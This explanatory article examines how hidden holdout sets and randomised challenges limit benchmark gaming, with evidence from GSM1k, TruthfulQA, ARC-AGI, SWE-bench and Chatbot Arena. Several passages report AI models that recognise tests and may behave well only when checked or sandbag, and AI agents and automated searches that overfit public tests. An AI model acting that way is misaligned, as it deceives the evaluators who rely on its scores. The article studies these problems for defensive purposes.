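# Private holdout sets and randomised challenge tests: how they limit the gaming of evaluations, and what they cost

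## What goes wrong when a score becomes a target, and what can hidden and random tests do?

An evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and reports a score. In machine learning, it is usually a benchmark, a shared collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets anyone compare AI models. MMLU, a well-known example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives now quote their company's MMLU result to shareholders. Customers and investors look at such numbers too, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to run standardised evaluations, as Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

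Once money, rank or approval depends on a score, a developer gains by raising it, whether or not the model improves. Evaluators can defend against this mainly by keeping some test items secret or by picking tests at random, so that nobody can prepare for the specific ones chosen. The advice to hide test data is old. Hardt writes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use.

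The problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives an example from heart surgery: after New York's health department began to publish hospitals' death rates, hospitals started to avoid severely ill patients. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had set out a year earlier. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top score partly reflects luck. In the extremal form, a relation that holds for ordinary systems breaks down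 for extreme ones. In the causal form, score and quality share a cause, such as careful training, so a shortcut that bypasses this cause can raise the score without raising quality. In the adversarial form, someone deliberately exploits the difference between the measure and the goal. The amount of harm depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. The law is very weak if ξ follows a normal distribution, but if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top values of M a higher score goes with a lower G.

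### True performance, measured performance and the gap

True performance is how well a system does on the cases that matter in use. No one observes it directly. Measured performance is the system's score on an evaluation, and the measurement gap, ξ in the equation above, is measured performance minus true performance. Dave and colleagues use a similar measure in a simulated market for AI models. They subtract the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what a benchmark tests from the benchmark's published score. A positive result means that the score overstates what those consumers get.

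A score can also understate a model's ability if the tests are faulty, and hiding the tasks or drawing them at random does not fix this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software engineering tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, are also broken.

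Gaming an evaluation means raising measured performance in ways that leave true performance unchanged or lower it, whereas honest improvement raises both. For example, a model's score on an arithmetic test rises if the model is trained to do arithmetic better or if it is given the answer key, but the answer key doesn't improve its arithmetic.

Accidental contamination is harder to classify. A developer who trains on a large part of the web may take in test questions without knowing it, and the resulting gap can look exactly like the result of cheating. Intent is a poor way to decide what counts as gaming. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied automated searches in which language models write programs and a selection step favours the ones that measure best. The surviving programs drifted towards the configurations that the test happened to measure, although nobody had set out to cheat.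 In one task, the winning program obeyed a rule against writing configuration values into the program as constants, but it read the value while running and branched on it. It makes more sense to ask whether any pressure favoured higher scores. Selection pressure of this kind counts as gaming, and a stray test question in a web crawl does not. An evaluator who only wants a correct score has to deal with both, but the difference matters for penalties.

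### The two defences, and an example with round numbers

A private holdout is a fixed set of test items that the tested party never sees. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, follows the common practice of using a public set for development and a private one for evaluation. According to its description, the private set protects against contamination, "not against every form of gaming", and only for entries that the organisers can rerun themselves.

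A randomised challenge is a test whose content or timing is drawn at random, so that the tested party cannot predict it. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generates its hidden cases instead of storing them. A program takes a public case, such as a fault on an electricity network, and redraws its numbers using a secret random seed, the starting value that determines every later draw. It keeps a new case only if a reference program can still solve it. Anyone can read how the generator works, but only the operator knows which cases a round contains. The tests are therefore both hidden and random, as in many other designs.

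Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 equally hard test items, some public and some hidden. An honest developer's model answers 80% of the items correctly, on public and hidden items alike. A gaming developer's model also has a true performance of 80%, but its developer has raised its score on the public items to 85%. Its hidden score is therefore five points below its public score.

The evaluator makes two separate choices about the hidden items. The first is the hidden budget share, which is the share of all tests run that are hidden or random. With 200 hidden items out of 1,000, it is 20%. The second is the hidden weight, which is the share of the final score that comes from those tests. (Some papers give its complement, the public weight.) If the 200 hidden items counted for half of the final score, a hidden weight of 50%, the gaming developer's final score would be 82.5%, and the measurement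 gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.5. This requires no extra items, but it makes the score noisier, because half of it depends on a fifth of the questions.

Any test is a sample of the questions the evaluator might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians measure this noise by the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score over all possible questions. For a share p of correct answers on n independent items, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and all 1,000 items, it is about 1.3 points. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the honest developer's scores would fall within two standard errors, between 77.5% and 82.5%. With 200 items, the standard error is 2.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many items.

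### Four ways in which the gap opens

**Test items leak into training.** Developers train language models on text from the web, where benchmark questions and their solutions also circulate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the company's own benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and compares training on the solutions to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Searching the training data for exact copies finds only some of the leaked items. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews work showing that such searches miss paraphrased items and near-duplicates, and that samples from a common source often end up in both the training data and the test.

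A private holdout addresses this cause directly, as long as it stays private. Keeping it private is harder than it sounds. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, three of twelve task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration. A randomised challenge also works if it creates new items, but a random draw from a published pool does not help against a model that has memorised the pool.

**Developers select on repeated scores.** Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type in a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A developer cannot get hold of tomorrow's questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site nevertheless let a few companies try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.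 (Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.)

Choosing the best-scoring of many versions inflates the reported score through luck. If 27 versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and each answers its own 1,000 questions, the best will score about 82.5% on average. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores. Retesting the winning version on a fresh random draw of questions does remove the advantage, and its average score falls back to 80%. A private holdout has the same effect if the evaluator uses it once, at the end, but repeated use adds to the problem. *BAITBENCH* treats repeated queries to one holdout as a separate route by which test information reaches a model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) had already pointed to machine learning competitions, where contestants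 repeatedly submit to the same fixed set.

**Training narrows to the tested tasks.** A developer can train a model for the kind of question in a test without seeing the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of multistep mathematical reasoning. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. This lead disappeared after every model received the same additional training on similar tasks, which suggests that most of it came from test preparation.

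Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist that this is "not a malpractice", and under the definitions above it need not be gaming. If users want multiple-choice questions answered, practice at answering them is a real improvement. The problem arises when the practice does not help with what users do want. A private holdout of the same type will not detect this, because the preparation also helps with unseen questions in the same format. In one experiment that suggests as much, newer models had no visible advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. The newer models then led on those benchmarks too, which memorised answers would not easily explain.

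Random choice is the better defence here, provided that the draw covers a wide range of tasks. Truong and Koyejo point out that developers gain nothing from work on tasks outside a published fixed list, but benefit from improving across many tasks if any of them may come up. Withholding a benchmark's content has less certain effects. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, evaluators withheld both the items and the weights given to different abilities. The gap between score and user satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test, since they chose the structure of the simulated market themselves.

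**The system behaves differently when it recognises a test.** In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve language models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the test as more test-like half the time. The twelve models did so in roughly 76% to 89% of pairs. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only because someone is checking, or might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), so its test results could be better or worse than its behaviour in real use. It is less clear whether recognising a test often changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that trained a model to act differently under test, and a study of reasoning models in which the models' statements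 that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

Keeping questions secret does little to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. A new question can still read like an exam question, and a model that recognises the public items as tests will probably recognise the hidden ones too, so comparing its scores on the two sets would not reveal the problem. Testing at random times helps more, if the evaluator can place the test in ordinary traffic and make it look like the rest.

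### Telling gaming from bad luck

A hidden score five points below the public one may be a sign of gaming, or the developer may have had an unlucky draw of questions. The evaluator needs a rule for deciding when to flag a developer, such as when the shortfall exceeds a certain number of points. The rule's detection power is the probability that it flags a developer who is gaming, and its false positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest one.

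Suppose the evaluator splits the 1,000 items into 500 public and 500 hidden. An honest developer's two scores should agree except for noise. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5. If the evaluator flags every developer whose hidden score is more than 2.5 points below their public score, the gaming developer is caught about 85% of the time, but about 16% of honest developers are flagged too. Raising the threshold to 5 points cuts false accusations to about 2%, but the gaming developer is then caught only about half the time. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires more items.

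A flag is therefore a reason to look further, for example through an audit, which is a closer and more expensive check of a chosen participant. An audit can lead to a penalty, such as disqualification or the loss of a payment. Audits can also use randomness. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the people who supply the tests commit to their questions in advance, keep them private until the round ends and never reuse them. A public source of random numbers then decides which questions they must reveal for inspection, so they cannot prepare by fixing only those questions. Suppliers who manipulate the results lose money and reputation. The scheme checks the examiners because hidden tests shift some of the need for trust onto whoever keeps them.

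Researchers have also put all these parts into a single mathematical model of federated learning, where several organisations train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Each sends a central server only its proposed changes to the shared model, and the server combines these changes without seeing the data. A participant can therefore send changes that score well on the server's metrics but do little to improve the shared model.

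*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which the server moves first. The server announces how it will combine the participants' changes, and how it will reward, audit and punish participants. The participants then decide how much to train and how much to manipulate. The server's evaluation combines private holdouts with random challenges in a proportion called the challenge mix ratio. The paper assumes that these tests measure true performance, whereas rewards depend on signals that participants can influence. This is a simplification, because a real hidden score has a standard error and test recognition can distort it.

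The model also measures the damage from gaming as the Price of Gaming, 1 − U_game/U_honest, where U_game is the welfare, or true performance, when participants game and U_honest is what honest behaviour would have produced. This differs from the measurement gap. Suppose the gaming developer in the example could have reached a true accuracy of 84% by spending the same effort on honest work. The measurement gap on the public items is still five points, but the Price of Gaming is 1 − 80/84, or just under 5% of the performance users could have had.

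## How far do public scores exceed scores on hidden tests?

Researchers can't observe true performance directly, so they estimate the measurement gap by giving the same system a public test and a hidden one, then subtracting the hidden score from the public score. Gaming is only one possible cause of the difference. The hidden questions may be harder, which lowers an honest developer's score too, and on a test of a few hundred questions chance alone can change a score by several points. The difference can also understate the gap, because practising a test's format raises both scores.

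A comparison of public and hidden scores is fair only if the hidden test matches the public one in content and difficulty, and developers have had no contact with the hidden test. Few comparisons meet both conditions.

### From ImageNet to GSM1k

During the 2010s, image-recognition researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and reused its test images year after year. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and ran existing models on both sets. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, which the researchers concluded were slightly harder. Overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of particular data and does worse on anything else, would have made progress on the old images carry over poorly to the new ones. Instead, a lead of one point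 on the old images went with a lead of more than one point on the new ones. The drop therefore arose with little or no gaming, so a gap of this size does not prove that developers cheated.

In competitions on the website Kaggle, contestants submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of a hidden test set, while the final ranking depends on another part, which the organisers use only once. The two parts usually come from a random split of the same data, so they are about equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle contestants mostly trained their models on data the organisers supplied, and the test answers weren't circulating on the web.

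Language models learn from web text, which often includes the answers to public tests. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of over 1,000 new school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, and kept nearly all of them private. Some models were up to 13% less accurate on the new problems, although the largest drop was 8% in a later revision of the paper. Models that showed more signs of having memorised GSM8K tended to have larger drops. A difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain that pattern, because harder problems should also have lowered the scores of models that had memorised nothing.

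### Rebuilding a hidden twin of TruthfulQA

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, went further in ruling out unequal difficulty. They used TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs, such as the belief that the brain stops changing in a person's mid-twenties. Its creators had published every question, so the researchers later wrote a matching hidden test, which they call a retro-holdout. For each new question, a writer picked an original at random and imitated its topic and sentence structure. The writers avoided facts that became known only after the original test came out, and they didn't use a language model, in case its writing patterns biased the result.

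The researchers then tried to tell the two sets apart in four ways, revising the new questions until all four attempts failed:

- **Difficulty.** Three older models, whose training data predated TruthfulQA, answered both sets. They could not have memorised either, so their scores should agree. The scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, which was within the margin of error.
- **Machine classification.** The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to sort questions into old and new. It was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
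- **Similarity of meaning.** A program turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how alike the questions within each set were. The researchers then shuffled the two sets together and divided them at random, 10,000 times, to see whether the real division stood out.
- **Human judgement.** Twenty-three people saw three questions at a time, two old and one new, and tried to pick the new one. They succeeded in 31.3% of 230 rounds, slightly less often than by guessing.

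Twenty models then took both tests, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and several models with downloadable weights. Scores on the public test were up to 16 percentage points higher than on the hidden test. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a smaller open model.

The check found no difference in difficulty between the two sets, but it was fairly weak, so difficulty could still explain some of the gaps. For two of the three older models, the margin of error was between 7 and 8 points, so the check could have missed a difference of 5. Older models are also less capable, which can hide a difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues give the analogy of a primary school pupil, who would do about equally well on tests of secondary-school and university mathematics because both are out of reach. A difference that the checks missed could explain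 a gap of 4 or 5 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 13 or 16.

The evidence also comes from a small part of one benchmark. TruthfulQA used a version of GPT-3 to filter many of its questions, keeping the ones it got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering, and the retro-holdout covers only unfiltered questions in the misconceptions category.

*Benchmark Inflation* concludes that "evaluation gaming is undeniably occurring", but it counts any process that opens a systematic gap between public and hidden scores as gaming. That includes accidental contamination, and the scores do not show whether a gap came from contamination or cheating. The amount of visible memorisation did not predict the size of the gap either. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, Mistral 7B reproduced a masked wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word in 15% of cases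 and GPT-3.5 in 10%, yet GPT-3.5 had the larger gap. With only three models to compare, this mismatch may be chance.

Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. BERT could distinguish them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, and the similarity check gave a p-value of 3%, below their 5% limit. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this unusual if both sets had the same origin. Some of the drop on GSM1k may therefore come from differences between the problems. But the result was close to the limit, and TruthfulQA and its twin passed the same check with a p-value of 6.7%.

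### Small gaps on ARC-AGI-2

Some test makers create a hidden version of the test from the start. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the second edition has 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation tasks in addition to the public ones, and that the organisers report top scores only on the hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states that contestants in the 2025 competition saw their semi-private score after each submission but their private score only after the competition had closed.

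The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 calibrated its public and semi-private sets against each other, so they are better suited than most to measuring a gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system whose developer chose its final settings using the 120 public evaluation tasks. It scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The same system scored 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, which the paper calls a fully blind evaluation. That description is somewhat generous, because the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 include tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

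*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) also found that public scores did not overstate hidden ones. Its experiments with small open models on ARC-AGI-2 raised one semi-private score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and the score on public tasks had predicted the final method's result. Scores from repeated runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of almost 2 points, so some noise comes from the system itself and would remain even with unlimited tasks.

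*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC-AGI, is less reassuring. It reports that scores fell by 10–20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of the 66 papers gave both scores, and they may not be typical. The survey suggests that the true problem is probably larger, because researchers whose systems did badly on the hidden set have a reason to leave that score out. Differences in difficulty between the sets may also explain part of the drop, which would make the problem smaller. The survey covers both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and the makers of ARC-AGI-2 evened out the distribution of difficulty, which suggests that it was less even in ARC-AGI-1.

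The third edition no longer uses matched public and private sets. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the private environments are much harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind, so that a developer who optimises for the public set gains little. This probably makes the private score a better test of general ability, but subtracting it from the public score no longer gives an estimate of gaming, because even a developer who had never looked at the public set would score lower on the private one.

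### Coding benchmarks

In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the set of software tasks that OpenAI stopped recommending because of contamination and faulty tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page, reports that the best models solved over 70% of the tasks in Verified but only about 23% in the new public set. The drop of nearly 50 points may reflect the harder tasks as well as contamination.

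The gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro doesn't show how far public scores exceed hidden ones, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified require changes to only one or two lines of code. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out such small edits, and its solutions average 107 lines across four files. It also draws on different software projects. Neither score is a hidden one, since the 23% comes from the public part of SWE-Bench Pro.

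Separate evidence indicates that contamination inflated scores on Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. If all 31 solutions depended on leaked information, they would add about 6 points to a score on 500 tasks. The total effect could be larger, because leaked information may have helped with ordinary tasks too. When OpenAI used the same questioning on SWE-bench Pro, it found rarer and milder contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix.

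SWE-bench Pro has hidden parts of its own. Besides the 731 public tasks, there are 276 commercial tasks from 18 private codebases obtained from startups and 858 held-out tasks from open-source projects. The published comparisons cover only the public and commercial sets:

| Model and source | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Scale Labs | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
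| GPT-5, Scale Labs | 23.1 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 (high), Deng and colleagues | 41.8 | 15.7 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Deng and colleagues | 42.7 | 9.1 | 33.6 |

The larger differences in the lower two rows probably come from how the researchers ran the models. Scale Labs gave some models at most 50 turns and a capped budget, and others 250 turns and no cap. GPT-5's public score rose from about 23% to about 42% between its listings, so a change of settings can change a score by more than the gap the comparison is supposed to measure.

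The upper two rows are more credible. If the tasks were independent, each difference would have a standard error of just under 3 points, so GPT-5's drop would be unlikely to be chance and Claude Opus 4.1's would be uncertain. But tasks from the same software project resemble each other. Models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects and more than 50% from others, so the selection of projects, 11 public and 18 commercial, adds much uncertainty. Startup code may also be harder to work with. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, reports a similar drop for a 2026 model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 61.5% to 51.5%.

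The held-out set would make a much better comparison. Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public set, using different projects of the same type, and kept it private so that they could later check for overfitting. Scale Labs says it will not publish the results on its leaderboards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores on the held-out set could show how much of that rise carried over to unseen projects. On a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, Scale Labs lists a top score of 99.4%.

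*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity, using a benchmark built from recent software issues. The best system solved 22.96% of the new issues from projects that the original SWE-bench had used, and 18.89% of those from other projects. The other projects were smaller and simpler on average, so their issues should have been easier. However, only about 200 of the benchmark's roughly 1,300 tasks came from the familiar projects, so the score on those tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

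Much larger gaps are possible when an automated system optimises for a public test with little supervision. *The benchmarkpocalypse*, by the programmer Dan Luu, describes leaving an AI agent to work for a month on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. On a broad public set of speed tests, the result was 1.4 times as fast as a leading engine. On a second set that Luu had held back, it was ten times slower than that engine, and some cases took too long to finish. Luu had told the agent not to overfit. When Luu also told it that the work would be judged on a holdout, the improvements carried over moderately well. This is one anecdote, and the second set was not designed to match the first, but a difference in difficulty would normally slow both engines rather than reverse their order.

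### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If hidden tests resist gaming, one might expect them to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks, 56 with public test data and 4 with private data. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Their index compares the difference between the first and fifth scores, s₁ − s₅, with the standard error of that difference:

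S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

The index S is close to 1 if the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 if they are clearly separated. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the researchers class as high saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, either in a direct comparison or in a statistical model that accounted for age and other properties. They advise benchmark makers against relying on private test sets alone.

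Four private benchmarks are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if none of them had been highly saturated, a simple count could not have shown that secrecy helps, because four benchmarks picked at random from these 60 would give the same result about 6.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The study also looked at each benchmark at only one moment, so it measured how saturated they were, not how fast they became so.

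Saturation also differs from a measurement gap. If five honest developers all reach 97% on a hidden test, the test is saturated but the gap is zero. Akhtar and colleagues allow for this case, calling saturation neutral because it may reflect real mastery of a task. If contamination adds 10 points to the scores of all five leading models on a public test, the index hardly changes, because it depends on the differences between their scores. Private tests could therefore limit gaming very well even if they saturate as much as public ones.

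The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For a test of 1,000 questions with a top score of 85% and a fifth-highest score of 80%, their formula gives an index of 0.76, which is high saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, the index falls below 0.001. When they changed this setting, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same category. The choice matters less for the comparison between public and private tests, where the main weakness is the sample of four.

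### Can rankings be right when scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Kaggle study, believes that people have been trusting benchmark scores when they should trust rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that the order of the models often does. Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

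Inflated scores can leave a ranking unchanged, because a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Model A's measured lead over model B is its true lead plus A's measurement gap minus B's, so equal gaps cancel out, however large they are. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's public score exceeded its hidden score by 13.1 points and Mistral 7B's by 8.5, which shifted the public comparison by 4.6 points in GPT-3.5's favour. A shift of that size is enough to reverse the order of two models whose true scores are less than 4.6 points apart.

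Hardt accepts that rankings of language models are less reliable than ImageNet rankings. ImageNet competitors generally trained on the same data, but each language model developer collects its own, so a worse model may rank higher because its developer prepared it more for the test. Hardt also notes that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones.

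The proposed remedy is to give every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much better after this training. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), a single underlying factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores across all models, and for 93% within one model family. The researchers speculate that the smaller factors in ordinary scores reflect how much each model has practised each kind of task.

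This method compares what models could do after the same preparation, but a company that will use a model as it comes needs to know how well it works without further training. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to train the model, and may not get it. A correct ranking is of little use to a regulator who has set a minimum score, because every model might fall short of it.

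## Why does a hidden test set lose value with repeated use?

A developer can learn the answers to a hidden test without seeing the questions. Suppose the questions are true/false, and the developer submits two answer sheets that differ only on question 17. If the second sheet scores higher, its answer to question 17 is right. Working through 1,000 questions this way would take about 1,000 submissions, but there are faster methods. Developers can also benefit from earlier scores without meaning to.

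Organisers of popular tests report many scores. By 2024, ARC Prize's organisers had reported about 10,000 on the same 100 private puzzles, and they acknowledged that this risked overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

### Picking the best of many versions

The simplest way to exploit a hidden test is to submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the best of 27 equally good versions with independent errors scored about 2.5 points (two standard errors) too high. The advantage grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.7 points for two to 1.9 for ten, 3.2 for a hundred and 4.1 for a thousand.

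Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same questions, so picking the highest-scoring version gains less from luck. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU and GSM8K. Across all the individual answers it was 0.90, which would cut the 2.5-point advantage to 0.8. But leaderboards often rank models by the plain average of several benchmarks, and the correlation between the versions' averages was only 0.46, which leaves 1.9 points. It was lower because GSM8K, which has far fewer questions than MMLU, caused 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on GSM8K. The correlation also depends on what is treated as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang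 and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions.

An outsider doesn't know how many hidden versions there were or how correlated they were, so no single correction applies. Yang and Chen instead calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden versions the developer could have tried with a published lead still being statistically convincing. In their examples, 27 correlated versions require as much extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tried only one version. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing. One of these, the third-placed model's lead, is no longer convincing if the developer tried three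 or more versions.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case. Singh and colleagues tracked private model versions there from January to March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images is included.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. On this scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

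LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena, which runs the site, points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores do not really differ. It says that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has capacity for. It also objects to a simulation in the paper, in which the researchers chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The simulation is weak evidence, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

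A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. But fewer votes make the effect larger. The margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain more than 20 points. LMArena is right that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was noise, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from noise.

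LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep asking new questions, so the bias fades. A fixed test lacks this advantage, because running the same model on the same questions again would largely repeat the same luck. But the bias takes time to fade. If the site pools old and new votes, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after another 2,000. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Excluding votes cast before the release from the final score would remove the selection bias at once.

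Singh and colleagues would rather forbid developers to withdraw scores and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The best score among three equally good versions is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. LMArena replies that early testing helps developers find their best model, and that this benefits everyone. That is true if the versions differ in quality, but developers could still find their best model if every score were published. Private testing also gives developers a separate advantage by showing them what visitors tend to ask.

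### Learning from earlier scores

So far, the versions were all finished before the first score came out. In that case a standard result, Hoeffding's bound, limits the damage. If k systems each answer the same n independently drawn questions, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 questions, an evaluator can be 95% sure that a single score is within 4.3 points of the truth, that 1,000 scores are all within 7.3 points, and that a million scores are all within 9.4. These bounds hold for any level of accuracy, so they are more cautious than the standard error. A test of 1,000 questions can therefore serve a very large number of systems. For 10,000 scores on 100 puzzles, as in ARC Prize, the evaluator can be 95% sure only that all of them are within about 25 points, so a test that small can't serve as many systems.

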